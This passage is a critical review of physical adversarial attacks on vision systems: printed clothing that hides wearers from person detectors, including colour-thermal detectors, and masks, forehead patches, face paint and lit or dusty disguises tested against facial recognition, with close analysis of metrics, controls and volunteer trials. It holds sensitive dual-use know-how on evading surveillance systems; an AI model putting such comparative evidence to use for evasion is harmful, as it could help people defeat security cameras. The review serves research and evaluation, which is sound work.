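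The AdvReal clothes of Huang and colleagues worked best from the front and back when wearers turned through a full circle. Less of the pattern shows from the side, and the face, hands and feet stand out more. The paper's abstract reports 70% success on YOLOv12 "in physical scenarios", but the number comes from the simulated tests. The 86.2% average success rate that Wang and colleagues report across detectors also comes from simulated tests. Their printed camouflage evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most angles around the wearer. It is unclear whether the 86.2% average covers only white-box attacks, or whether the result for the printed camouflage was a white-box one.

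Some cameras combine an ordinary colour image with a thermal one, which shows people by their heat. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, attacked both images at once. Printed fabric misleads the detector in the colour image, and aluminium film misleads it in the thermal image. Each spot on the clothes has either print or film, and a program sets the arrangement and the colours together. They attacked detectors that merge the two images at the start, middle or end of processing, as well as a pair of separate detectors. In the physical test, five volunteers walked indoors and outdoors, between morning and nightfall, at 2 to 15 m and at every angle. The clothes evaded the detectors in 71% of 5,220 image pairs on average.

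The table separates white-box results from transfer results, and simulated clothes from printed ones. Every figure is a share of frames or images, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Clothing | Simulated, white-box | Simulated, transfer | Printed, white-box | Printed, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, T-shirt | 61%–74% | 10%–13% | 47%–57% | – |
| Li and colleagues, top and trousers | 97%–98% | 23%–94% | 82% | 65%–78% |
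| Huang and colleagues, top and trousers | 89% | 51%–78% | 84%–97% | 81%–100% |
| Zhou and colleagues, top, trousers and hat | 95% | 85%–95% | 86% | 63%–84% |
| Wang and colleagues, shirt and trousers | 97.5% | 63%–97% | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, colour and thermal | 98%–100% | 0.4%–99% | 61%–79% | – |

Some of these ranges come from favorable cases. Li and colleagues' transfer range for printed clothes covers two detectors, and the clothes were less effective against a third, SSD. Wang and colleagues' transfer range comes from three pairs of detectors that they chose as good examples. Huang and colleagues got their printed results in good light and at distances of at most 4 m.

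Even so, transfer has clearly improved since 2020, when a shirt made for one detector almost never worked on another. It is still erratic. A pattern that Zhu and colleagues made for one type of combined detector hid the wearer from another type in 99% of simulated images, but from the pair of separate detectors in only 1%. When they computed a single pattern against all four types, it succeeded in 76% to 99% of images on four detectors not used in the computation. This fits the theory of ensemble attacks, although these transfer figures are for simulated clothes.

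### What counts as hiding someone

Most of these studies count a person as hidden if no box that the detector draws fits them well enough. They measure the fit as intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one of the boxes}}$$

Studies usually count a person as detected only if the detector's box and the correct box around the whole person have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the detector draws a box around a woman's head and chest that fills the top 40% of the correct box, the IoU is 0.4. The study counts her as hidden, but a real camera system would still report a person and set off the alarm.

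The choice of overlap threshold can change a result greatly. Against Faster R-CNN, the pattern made by Huang and colleagues succeeded in 99.6% of simulated images at a threshold of 0.5, 44% at 0.3 and only 7% at 0.1. In most of those images, then, the detector still drew a high-confidence box on the person, but the box fit badly. Huang and colleagues also used the 0.5 threshold for their printed clothes, so some of the near-perfect scores in the table may reflect badly fitting boxes rather than undetected people.

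Li and colleagues argue that the usual overlap threshold has led researchers to overestimate these attacks. When almost any overlapping box counts as a detection, the success rate of their own attack fell only from 93% to 86%, while AdvTexture's fell from 18% to 1.5%. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1, so their 86% is more impressive than it looks beside the other results.

Studies also use different confidence thresholds. Xu and colleagues (2020) ignored any box with a score below 0.7, whereas Zhou and colleagues (2025) counted boxes with scores as low as 0.3. Someone whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.5 would count as hidden in the first experiment and detected in the second.

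Detectors also miss some people in ordinary clothes, and without a control garment those misses count as successes for the pattern. Zhu and colleagues controlled for this by also testing their volunteers in ordinary clothes and in clothes with a random arrangement of print and film. The detectors missed them 14% of the time on average in both. The adversarial clothes raised the miss rate by about 57 percentage points. Since the random version did no better than ordinary clothes, this gain must come from the optimisation, not the loud colours or the film.

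Controls matter most at long range, where detectors perform worse even without an attack. In simulated tests by Wang and colleagues, their optimised camouflage succeeded in 96% of images at 3 m and 61% at 9 m. Random camouflage rose from 17% to 32%, so the optimised pattern's advantage shrank from 79 points to 29. AdvCaT, a natural-looking camouflage that Hu's group published in 2023, scored 29% at 9 m, slightly worse than random camouflage, though without that control it would appear to be partly effective.

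Zhou and colleagues report no plain-clothes control for their filmed outfits, so some unknown part of their 86% comes from people the detector would have missed anyway. In their simulated tests, Xu and colleagues used a decent substitute for such a control, counting a success only if the detector missed the person in the shirt and found a companion in normal clothes.

### Frames and passes

Often a single detection is enough for an alert, so a garment has to work in every frame of a pass. If it works in a share $s$ of frames, and frames are independent of one another, the chance that it works in all $n$ of them is

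$$P = s^{\,n}$$

For a garment that evades detection in 95% of frames ($s = 0.95$), this gives about a 21% chance that its wearer stays undetected for 30 frames ($n = 30$), or roughly one second of video. For an even chance, the garment would have to evade detection in 97.7% of frames.

Consecutive video frames look alike, so a detector that misses a person in one frame tends to miss them in the next. Zhou and colleagues reported success over whole clips as well as single frames. Their printed outfit evaded YOLOv3 in 86% of frames, but it evaded the detector throughout only 19 of the 48 clips (39.6%), each of which lasted about three seconds, or 180 frames. If the frames had been independent, the chance of evading detection for a whole clip would have been less than one in a hundred billion.

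Assuming that frames fail independently therefore greatly underestimates how often the clothes work for a whole clip, though the per-frame figure still greatly overestimates it. The comparison slightly understates the clothes' performance, because a frame counted as a success if the box had either a low score or a bad fit, while a clip needed both throughout. Since failures cluster, the outfit probably works very well on some paths past a camera and badly on others, and its wearer would have no way of telling which kind of path they were on.

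The per-frame rate can also hide large differences between designs. When Zhou and colleagues optimised the pattern frame by frame, without the extra weight on the worst frames, the printed outfit evaded detection in 71% of frames but stayed hidden throughout only two of 48 clips (4%). The version with the extra weight evaded detection in 86% of frames, a moderate improvement, but stayed hidden for a whole clip about ten times as often. Most of the other studies report results only for individual frames or separate images, so it is hard to say how many of their wearers would have got past a camera.

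### Why printed clothes do worse than simulated ones

In the table, printed clothes generally do worse than simulated ones in white-box tests, by 9 points for the outfit with the hat and by almost 30 for the thermal clothing. The AdvReal clothes are an exception, perhaps because the simulated wearers appeared at random angles and the photographs of real wearers were an easier test.

The clearest documented failure involved distance. Huang and colleagues printed several older patterns as well as their own, and took about 37 photographs of people wearing each pattern at each distance. These are the success rates against YOLOv5 in good light.

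| Printed pattern | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 patch | 81% | 35% | 27% |
| The 2020 T-shirt pattern | 81% | 73% | 8% |
| AdvTexture | 97% | 82% | 21% |
| AdvReal, made for YOLOv2 | 81% | 93% | 97% |

AdvTexture worked almost perfectly at 2 m but was mostly useless at 4 m, and most street cameras are farther than that from the people they film. The pattern probably failed because the image lost the fine detail it relied on. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter as many pixels on the pattern, and many detectors then shrink the image further. When software reduces a video frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 416, a person 400 pixels tall becomes about 87 pixels tall, and a stripe five pixels wide becomes roughly one pixel wide.

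The AdvReal clothes worked better at greater distances, and Huang and colleagues conclude that their pattern works on a large scale and needs little resolution. They may be right, but they optimised it for simulated distances of 1 to 4 m, which includes every distance in the printed test, so their results don't show how well it works at 10 m.

Light has less predictable effects. In poor light at 4 m, the success rate of the same AdvReal clothes fell from 97% to 34%, while that of a version made for YOLOv3 barely changed. At 2 m, poor light raised the 2020 T-shirt pattern's success rate from 81% to 100% but lowered the 2019 patch's from 81% to 35%. Most figures come from about 37 photographs, so one photograph changes the result by nearly three points, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Light changes a pattern's colours and contrast, and how much this matters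 seems to depend on the pattern.

The effect of folds is better understood, because two groups have tested designs that ignore them. Xu and colleagues' printed shirt evaded detection in 57% of frames when they used a spline to model bending cloth, and in 37% when they didn't. Without simulated cloth, the success rate of Zhou and colleagues' outfit fell from 86% to 57%, and the outfit hid its wearer for a whole clip in only one of 48 attempts.

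The effect of the camera's own processing is harder to isolate. Both Xu's group and Zhu's filmed on phones, which may sharpen and compress video differently from a surveillance camera. Processing can undo much of an attack that wasn't designed to withstand it. In a digital experiment reported in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that adds noise to the whole image. It cut the accuracy score of the detector DETR from 80% to 13%, but resizing the altered images to their original dimensions brought the score back to 67%. Clothing designers usually allow for resizing through expectation over transformation, but they can only allow for processing they know about.

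### Putting attacks on equal terms

Designers usually compare a new pattern with older ones, and the older ones nearly always perform worse. The older patterns' scores also vary greatly between papers. The table shows how two well-known designs performed in simulated tests by other groups.

| Tested by | Detector | AdvTexture (2022) | AdvCaT (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 56% | 0% |
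| Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 81% | 41% |
| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 39% | 74% |
| Li and colleagues, fixed pose | Fast R-CNN | 23% | 97% |
| Li and colleagues, varied poses | Fast R-CNN | 7% | 26% |

This spread comes partly from differences in the detectors, in how each group rendered the person, and in how much clothing the pattern covered. The last two rows differ mainly in whether the figure moves. AdvCaT, which was optimised on a static model, fell from 97% to 26% once the pose varied. A group with a new method also has little incentive to spend weeks getting the best results from someone else's.

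A shared benchmark avoids this. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, imported 23 published attacks into a driving simulator and tested them on 48 detectors. Thirteen of the attacks target people, and the rest target vehicles and traffic signs. Every pattern appeared in the same scenes, with the same ten kinds of weather, eight viewing directions and five distances. Lian and colleagues also build the control into their definition of success:

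$$\text{success} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{pattern}}}{R_{\text{plain}}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of people that the detector finds, with and without the pattern. If a detector finds 90% of plainly dressed people and 72% of people wearing the pattern, the attack has a success rate of 20%, even though the detector misses 28% of the people wearing the pattern. By this measure, the printed thermal clothing of Zhu and colleagues would have a success rate of about 66% instead of 71%.

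Most attacks on person detectors had success rates below 20%, and AdvTexture performed best. Attacks on vehicles did much better, with some above 70%. Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to design methods, since most attacks on person detectors used flat patches, while the stronger vehicle attacks used 3D models. They also found that the most accurate detectors were not necessarily the hardest to fool, although the YOLO series resisted most attacks.

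These low figures deserve some weight because they come from people who had no pattern of their own to promote. But the figures probably understate what clothing can do now. The benchmark predates all the outfits from 2025 and 2026, and most of its tests were transfer tests, which tried old patterns against newer detectors. At least one of the thirteen, AdvPattern, was designed for a different task, fooling software that recognises the same person on different cameras. The whole benchmark is also a simulation, so it doesn't measure the effects of printing.

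Winter and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer from convolutional networks to vision transformers, a newer type of network that compares all parts of an image with one another. They conclude that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors, but their results support a narrower claim, because some of these detectors lost most of their accuracy. They measured the relative fall in a standard accuracy score under the strongest attack, computed on three surrogate models. DINO, a recent detector built entirely from transformers, lost between 15% and 40%. DETR, which puts a transformer on top of a convolutional backbone, lost about 90%. A version of Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone lost 78% to 86% when the surrogates were convolutional.

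Using a transformer does not by itself protect a detector. DINO's resistance may come from its size or training. Attacks worked best against DINO when the surrogate was the Mask R-CNN whose backbone was from the same family as DINO's, as expected if attacks transfer better between models with shared designs.

None of this is direct evidence about clothing. Winter and colleagues left out physical attacks because nobody can standardise the lighting and printing. They also left out patches because these are meant to be visible, so measures of how faint a change is cannot compare them fairly with whole-image noise. The clothing studies offer a little evidence. Printed outfits made for other detectors evaded Deformable DETR, which also uses a transformer, in 63% of frames in tests by Zhou and colleagues and 65% in tests by Li and colleagues.

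### Old detectors and a handful of wearers

Designers were still computing patterns on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 in 2025, although those detectors date from 2017 and 2018. This matters because older patterns mostly do not carry over to newer models. In simulated tests by Huang and colleagues, AdvTexture succeeded in 75% of images against YOLOv3 but 20% against YOLOv12. Their own pattern, computed on YOLOv2, carried over much better, succeeding in 78% of images against YOLOv3 and 70% against YOLOv12. These detectors are all public, and a company's privately trained detector could give quite different results.

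The small number of wearers is a bigger weakness. Zhu and colleagues had five volunteers, which is a lot for this field, and Zhou and colleagues do not say how many people wore their outfit. Even thousands of frames of five people are very little evidence of how results vary with height, build or skin colour, or of whether the clothes would work on a child or a wheelchair user. Simulation has not filled this gap, because Zhou and colleagues optimised their clothes on a single standard-size male body walking in a straight line. If a garment works by suppressing the features a detector usually relies on, it could well fail more often on bodies for which it was not optimised.

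People at a demonstration also carry bags, fold their arms and stand behind one another, all of which can hide parts of a printed pattern. Huang and colleagues tested mild occlusion by covering the middle ninth of each simulated patch with a grey square. A rucksack strap and a placard could easily cover more. Against YOLOv2, their own pattern dropped only from 89% to 84%, but AdvTexture dropped from 56% to 22%.

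## Laboratory tests and volunteer trials against facial recognition

A pattern meant to defeat facial recognition has to fit on or beside the face, so it has far less room than a pattern on clothing. Researchers have fooled recognition models with glasses, stickers, masks and paint, but most of those models ran on the researchers' own computers. In the strongest result, a printed mask hid 29 of 30 walking volunteers from a model the mask's designers knew. In a later trial, dusty safety goggles with no computed pattern also defeated most attempts at recognition.

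### Glasses, stickers and makeup

Mahmood Sharif and colleagues designed their printed glasses in 2016 by drawing frames of one solid colour onto photographs of the wearer, then letting a program adjust the colours until the model failed. The frames covered at most about 6.5% of the face image, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports a success rate of over 80% for avoiding recognition. The success rate for impersonation depended on whom the wearer was impersonating. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the same group later trained a network to produce glasses that did not depend on the wearer's face.

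Glasses frames have little surface to print on, so other groups used stickers on hats, patches on the face and printed bandages. Patterns fitted to one model tended to fail on others. Some designers responded by making their patterns resemble parts of real faces, which Wei and colleagues say helped them work across models. This makes sense if different recognition models rely on similar facial features.

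Makeup is less conspicuous than a sticker, and programs have designed eye shadow and lipstick to fool facial recognition. The older art project CV Dazzle used hair and makeup without such a program. A makeup design that works when software paints it onto a photograph may fail when a person applies it by hand. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that lipstick designed for impersonation also had to suit one particular wearer. Wei and colleagues write that designers mostly argue that their work looks inconspicuous, without measuring whether people notice it.

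### A mask for any wearer

Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, computed one pattern for a fabric face mask that anybody could wear. They measured likeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Apart from a smoothness penalty, their program minimised

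$$\mathbb{E}_{k,\,x_k,\,t}\Big[\cos\big(F(x_k \oplus t(p)),\,e_k\big)\Big]$$

where $k$ is a person, $x_k$ is a photograph of that person and $e_k$ is the embedding on file for them. As before, $F$ is the recognition model and $t(p)$ is the pattern after a random change in its appearance. A designer who wants a personal mask keeps $k$ fixed. Zolfi and colleagues instead averaged over 500 photographs of 100 people.

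In simulation, the average similarity between a person's face and their embedding on file was about 0.7 without a mask and about 0.1 with the mask designed for everybody. Masks tailored to individuals lowered the score by only about another 0.1.

The researchers then had 15 men and 15 women walk down a long corridor past a network camera, once for each of seven conditions. The system used the same model they had used to compute the pattern, a version of the widely used recognition method ArcFace. A frame counted as a match if the similarity exceeded 0.38, and the system named a person only after matching them in seven frames out of ten. It recognised bare-faced volunteers in 75% of the frames where it found a face, but wearers of the fabric mask in only 6%. It did not name 29 of the 30 wearers at any point in the walk.

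The threshold made this a fairly hard test for the mask. Zolfi and colleagues chose 0.38 so that 1% of comparisons between different people would wrongly count as matches. With a watchlist of 1,000 people, that rate would produce about ten false matches for each passer-by. A police force would therefore need a much stricter threshold, which would make evasion easier. Zolfi and colleagues had also added digital masks to the photographs on file, which helped the system recognise people in ordinary masks.

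The mask had a similar effect on other models tested with the same footage. But these models were all built on the same type of network, and in simulation the mask worked less well on models that differed more from the one it was computed on. A mask computed on a 100-layer model reduced the average similarity to 0.17 on a 50-layer model and 0.28 on an 18-layer one. Both averages are below the threshold of 0.38, but some individual faces may have scored above it.

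### A forehead patch and painted faces

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues computed a grey rectangular patch for the forehead without looking inside any model. Their program added soft grey spots one at a time and kept whichever most lowered ArcFace's similarity score. On a public set of photographs, the patch pushed 81% of pairs showing the same person below ArcFace's threshold for a match. It also worked on 86% of pairs with FaceNet and 99% with SphereFace, neither of which was used to compute it.

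Ten volunteers then wore the patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and in daylight, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. A frame seems to have counted as an error when the model rated a stranger in the database as more similar than the wearer, without a threshold in the usual sense. The trial had no filmed control with a bare forehead or a plain patch. Kaznacheev and colleagues call the patch universal, but their published procedure starts from two photographs of one person, and they don't say whether all ten volunteers wore the same design.

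Borsukiewicz and colleagues, with funding from the Luxembourg army, looked for a pattern that an ordinary person could paint on their face. They used only stripes and chevrons, so their program adjusted just widths, angles and colours to look for a single design that would work on every face. They computed patterns on four facial recognition models and tested them on ten, seven convolutional networks and three transformers. They first had ChatGPT paint the patterns onto photographs. With the best chevrons, the ten models recognised the person in only 26% of comparisons on average.

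The same chevrons did much worse on real faces. Twenty volunteers of varied ethnic backgrounds posed for 1,120 photographs, at two distances and in five head positions. Each model's threshold came from that day's photographs of unpainted faces. The models recognised the unpainted volunteers 99.5% of the time, those with a random pattern 95%, and those with the chevrons 80%. The light was good and the volunteers stood still, so recognition was easier than it would be with a street camera. Similarity scores fell towards the thresholds, so the chevrons might do better in poorer pictures or against a stricter threshold.

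The table compares the three attacks on real people. Every percentage is a share of frames or photo comparisons in which recognition failed.

| Attack | Computed on | Volunteers | Failures on that model | Failures on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfi and colleagues, mask | ArcFace | 30, walking | 94%–95% | similar, on related models |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues, forehead patch | ArcFace | 10, walking | 63%–72% | 92%–99% (FaceNet) |
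| Borsukiewicz and colleagues, painted chevrons | TransFace | 20, posing | 9% | 3%–51% |

In the last two rows, the attack worked better on some models it was not made for than on the one it was. Ordinary transfer cannot explain this. The chevrons were computed on a transformer called TransFace and caused failures 9% of the time there, but 45% and 51% of the time on two versions of FaceNet. FaceNet dates from 2015 and seems to be easily disrupted by anything on the face, so a high success rate against it is due as much to FaceNet's weakness as to the pattern.

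Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that larger convolutional models and transformers resist best. All three transformers resisted well, but size doesn't explain the convolutional models' results. Of three similar convolutional networks, the smallest recognised 97% of the chevron faces, the middle one 80% and the largest 95%.

### Personal patterns and unfamiliar crops

Many face attacks are made from photographs of the wearer. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) built a service that turns an uploaded portrait into a set of patterns to show on a phone held near the mouth. Each set takes between ten minutes and an hour to generate, so a thousand marchers would need between 167 and 1,000 hours of computing, which several machines could share. A universal pattern has to be computed only once and can then be copied for everyone.

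Computing time is probably a smaller problem than the need for a personal pattern. Every marcher would have to send a portrait to whoever ran the service, which would create a list of people who want to avoid recognition. Marchers could not swap patterns or pick one up on the day. A successful test on one person would also be weak evidence that the next person is protected, because each wears a different pattern. For impersonation, the method in *SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) needs photographs of the target as well as the wearer, and repeated access to the embeddings that the attacked model produces.

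If everyone wears the same mask, a defender who obtains one knows what they all look like. Zolfi and colleagues note that personal masks would be harder to detect for this reason. But only a universal pattern is practical for a crowd that wants to avoid recognition tomorrow.

Both kinds can fail because of how the system crops and resizes the picture. Different face detectors draw different boxes around the same face. Suppose one draws a box 200 pixels wide, another draws one 250 pixels wide, and the model needs an image 112 pixels wide. A ten-pixel stripe shrinks to 5.6 pixels in the first case and 4.5 in the second, and it also lands in a different place. A pattern tuned to the first crop may therefore have little effect on the same model when it receives the second.

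In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how much the preparation of a photograph affects attacks on face recognition. They kept the recognition model fixed and compared seven face detectors and four ways of resizing, using 3,000 photographs of 300 people. Resizing made little difference, but changing the detector cut an attack's success by up to 78%. With the detectors MTCNN and Dlib, one attack succeeded on either 53% or 96% of images, depending on which detector the attacker had used and which the system used. Varying the crops while computing the attack improved transfer by up to 27%.

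Bold shapes on a mask should be less sensitive to a shift of a few pixels than the faint noise that Croft and colleagues added digitally to photographs. But the groups behind the mask and the forehead patch did not test this in their transfer experiments, because both used MTCNN to crop the faces for every model. A real camera system may well use a different model and also prepare the images differently.

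### Disguises from a design workshop

Petrelli and colleagues asked six professional product designers to imagine ways of avoiding facial recognition, without telling them how the technology works. A two-hour workshop produced 120 ideas. The researchers merged similar ideas and kept 50. In spring 2021, during lockdown, they tested mock-ups on themselves with DeepFace, an open-source program that can run several recognition models. An idea passed only if it defeated every combination of model and camera they tried, and 19 passed.

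Masks and false facial parts that left the eyes and the bridge of the nose visible did not work against the facial recognition models, and neither did most makeup. Petrelli and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on the eyes and nose bridge and very little on the mouth and chin.

From the 19 successes they developed seven wearable disguises:

- three snoods, which are tubes of thin fabric pulled up over the face, printed with blobs, lines or crosses
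- a pair of dusty safety goggles
- glasses with small lights pointing outwards
- a straw hat, the "halo hat", with white lights under the brim
- a cap, the "rainbow hat", that casts moving coloured light on the face.

Comfort and safety required some compromises. The glasses had worked well in the laboratory with invisible light and more lamps, but that version was bulky and full of wires. The cap used much milder lights in place of a projector that cast geometric shapes on the face. Petrelli and colleagues later called it a mistake to prioritize the product over the technology, so the trial probably understates how well light can work against facial recognition.

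#### Three camera positions

Fourteen white volunteers first walked past cameras in three places. At a mock access gate, the camera faced them directly. In a corridor, it pointed down from above a door, under spotlights that left bright and dark patches. In a hall, it hung high in a corner like a security camera. The volunteers walked with bare faces and in every disguise, and they wore the glasses and hats with their lights both off and on.

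At the gate, both models identified all 14 bare faces. They did worse in the hall and the corridor. In the hall, the better model, Facenet512, identified more than 70% of people only when their faces were bare or they wore the halo hat unlit. In the corridor, it also passed 70% when they wore the lined snood. The other model, VGG-Face, apparently never reached 70% in either place, even with bare faces. A high camera and uneven light can thus hinder recognition even without a disguise. The researchers ran all the later trials at the gate, where the models worked best.

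#### Results by disguise and ethnicity

In the main trial in 2023, 39 people walked to the gate: 22 white, nine brown (all from India) and eight black (all from Nigeria). Each wore every disguise, giving 429 video clips. Petrelli and colleagues ran the clips through 54 versions of the system, covering every combination of six recognition models, three face detectors and three measures of distance. They took two frames a second and assigned each clip to the person the system matched most often. In January 2024 they reran the clips through three newer open-source models, QMagFace, ElasticFace and GhostFaceNet.

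The table gives the share of people whom the system identified correctly in 2023 and then in 2024.

| Disguise | White | Brown | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 100% | 89% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Glasses, lit | 59% → 73% | 89% → 100% | 62% → 88% |
| Rainbow hat, lit | 68% → 76% | 89% → 100% | 75% → 88% |
| Halo hat, lit | 55% → 45% | 78% → 100% | 75% → 88% |
| Goggles | 40% → 68% | 44% → 89% | 43% → 38% |
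| Snood with crosses | 48% → 95% | 56% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% → 90% | 33% → 89% | 25% → 50% |
| Snood with lines | 18% → 76% | 33% → 100% | 25% → 62% |

These figures overstate how well the software would perform in use, because each comes from the version that did best on that disguise and group, while an operator has to choose one version in advance. Many versions identified nobody wearing a snood. The groups are also small, and a single black volunteer changes that group's result by 12.5 percentage points.

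The snoods were the best disguises in 2023, but a year later they seemed almost useless on white and brown volunteers. QMagFace, which identified people best, was built to cope with poor pictures and seems able to work from the little of the face that shows through. The goggles lost less of their effectiveness, as a separate statistical analysis of one older and one newer version of the system also suggests. The lined snood cut the odds of a correct identification by about 95% on the older version and 76% on the newer, while the goggles cut them by about 75% on both.

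However, the improvement depended partly on a short list of candidates. With only 39 people on file, a small visible part of the face, such as an eyebrow, may be enough to tell them apart. Petrelli and colleagues added 3,000 strangers and reran one version of QMagFace. It still identified 95% of bare-faced white volunteers, but the rate fell from 62% to 20% for those in the lined snood, from 71% to 30% for those in the blob snood, and from 50% to 24% for those in goggles. A disguise that fails at an office door with 39 employees on file could still work against a police watchlist.

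QMagFace, however, still identified 75% of brown volunteers in the lined or blob snood. The choice of strangers may explain this. The 3,000 strangers came from a public photograph collection that, by a count Petrelli and colleagues cite, contains 10,000 white faces and only 20 Indian ones, so few of them were likely to resemble the Indian volunteers. When the Indian volunteers wore goggles, only 11% were correctly matched against the larger list.

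With the larger list, switching on the halo hat cut correct identifications of white volunteers from 90% to 24%. This is a good control because only the light changed. The hat appears to have done little for black volunteers. In 2023 the system identified 88% of them with bare faces and 75% under the lit hat, a difference of one person. Petrelli and colleagues say that the light made black volunteers easier to recognise, perhaps by bringing out their features, but their figures do not support this.

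The disguises also caused other people to be wrongly identified. In 2023, one bearded Indian volunteer was the most common wrong match for white volunteers, with 55 mistakes when their faces were bare and about 950 when they were in disguise. There were ten disguised clips for every bare one, so the rate of these mistakes rose by roughly 70%. On a police watchlist, a man with a face like his could attract alerts meant for somebody else.

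### Patterned and plain coverings compared

To measure what the computation adds, three of the groups also covered the same area with something that had not been computed. The table shows how often recognition failed, as a share of frames for the mask, photo pairs for the forehead patch and photo comparisons for the paint. The forehead figures come from digital tests.

| Covering and model | Plain or random | Part of another face | Computed pattern |
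|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, ArcFace (Zolfi and colleagues) | 45%–47% | 69%–72% | 94%–95% |
| Forehead patch, ArcFace (Kaznacheev and colleagues) | 2% | 6% | 81% |
| Forehead patch, FaceNet (Kaznacheev and colleagues) | 16% | 68% | 86% |
| Face paint, average of ten models (Borsukiewicz and colleagues) | 5% | – | 20% |

Computing a pattern clearly helps a great deal when the designer has the recognition model. The system in the corridor failed on 25% of frames of bare faces. An ordinary blue mask raised that failure rate by about 22 percentage points, and the computed pattern raised it by about another 47. Zolfi and colleagues also digitally placed a plain blue mask over the patterned one in their footage. Recognition rose from 6% of frames to 57%, about the same as for a real blue mask, which shows that the pattern caused most of the drop in recognition, rather than the covering of the mouth.

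The difference between the masks was even larger over whole walks. The computed fabric mask hid 29 of the 30 volunteers for a whole walk, while no control mask hid more than five. This was true even of the control printed with the lower half of somebody else's face, which defeated recognition in about 70% of frames.

The computed patch's advantage is less clear on a model the designer does not have access to. FaceNet failed on 68% of pairs when an unoptimised patch on the forehead showed part of another person's forehead. The computed patch raised this failure rate by only 18 percentage points, compared with 75 on ArcFace. Much of its success against FaceNet may therefore come from showing any convincing piece of the wrong face.

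Petrelli and colleagues did not test a plain snood, so their results don't show how much the printing added to the effect of the fabric. Identification rates differed among the three prints. When searching the larger list, the system identified 68% of white volunteers wearing the cross print but 20% of those wearing the line print. The print appears to matter even when no program designed it, though one print may simply have hidden more skin than another.

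Comparing designs that cover the same area is a fair way to test whether computing a pattern helps, but a person who wants to avoid recognition can also cover more of their face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues, who studied paint, say that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity, and the results with goggles support this. Computing a pattern matters most to someone who can cover only a small area, perhaps because the law forbids covering more or because doing so would attract attention. It may also matter more to mask wearers now that vendors have improved at recognising people in plain masks.

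### Where the trials disagree

Petrelli and colleagues report that some of their results contradict the computing literature. A mask with a printed nose and mouth failed in their laboratory, although the mask by Zolfi and colleagues had succeeded. Projecting another person's face onto the wearer's also failed, contrary to a 2019 study. Two of their three makeup designs failed, although computed makeup had worked on photographs. They infer that the earlier attacks succeeded because of the computation, regardless of the object used.

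The mask results don't really conflict, because the printed faces without a computed pattern that Zolfi and colleagues tested as controls also failed. The makeup results are harder to compare because the earlier study applied its designs digitally. One geometric makeup design made without computation did succeed in the workshop tests, so computation is not always necessary.

Petrelli and colleagues also say they found no earlier study with realistic surroundings and freely moving wearers. They overlook the corridor trial by Zolfi and colleagues, though it tested only masks and used a single camera position.

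Designers of recognition software should worry about the computed mask, because it exposes a weakness that ordinary use would never reveal. Someone deciding what to wear past an unknown camera learns more from the walking trials, which include bad angles, uneven light and people who are hard to recognise anyway. The evidence from these trials is still thin, because all the walkers approached one camera at a time, mostly indoors, and the systems used open models rather than the products that police buy.

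A better experiment would combine the two. Volunteers would walk past a camera in a computed pattern and in a plain covering of the same shape, and the system would use a model and a face detector that the pattern's designers had never seen.

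## Tests on cameras and products in use

Few people have tried adversarial patterns on cameras already in use, and most of them staged demonstrations, not trials. The best known is Bill Swearingen, who presented his noRecognition project in August 2026 at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas. A computer program generates the patterns, and he sells clothes printed with them to fund the work. By 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 against a goal of $5,000, according to rawveg's *The Camouflage Hoodie* (2026).

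### Eleven models, but not one pattern

Swearingen argues that a camera's software just turns pixels into objects, so anyone who controls the pixels can make it produce mistakes. His first attempts, shirts printed with text and shirts covered in dozens of faces, failed, so he moved on to dense geometric shapes. *DarkCogswell*, an account of the research published on the amateur-radio site hamradio.my, describes two groups of computers. One computes patterns from the inner workings of a model, much as Thys and colleagues did in 2019. The other varies the most successful patterns, tests the results on several models and keeps the best.

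Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports 31.7 million digital tests. That number reflects how long Swearingen searched, and most of the tests presumably scored patterns he then discarded. The article also describes the clothes as having patterns "good enough to scramble 11 computer vision models", but Swearingen claims less. He says he has beaten every model he tested but is still looking for one pattern that works on many of them at once. The difference matters because a person on the street wears one shirt and rarely knows which model a camera uses.

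The eleven models also do three different jobs, and "defeating" means something different for each.

| Job | Models, as listed by hamradio.my | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Person detection | YOLOv8n, YOLOv5s, two SSD detectors, and one model taken from a deployed camera | No box around the person |
| Face detection | InsightFace, RetinaFace and two versions of MTCNN | No box around the face |
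| Facial recognition | ArcFace and FaceNet | No match, or a match to somebody else |

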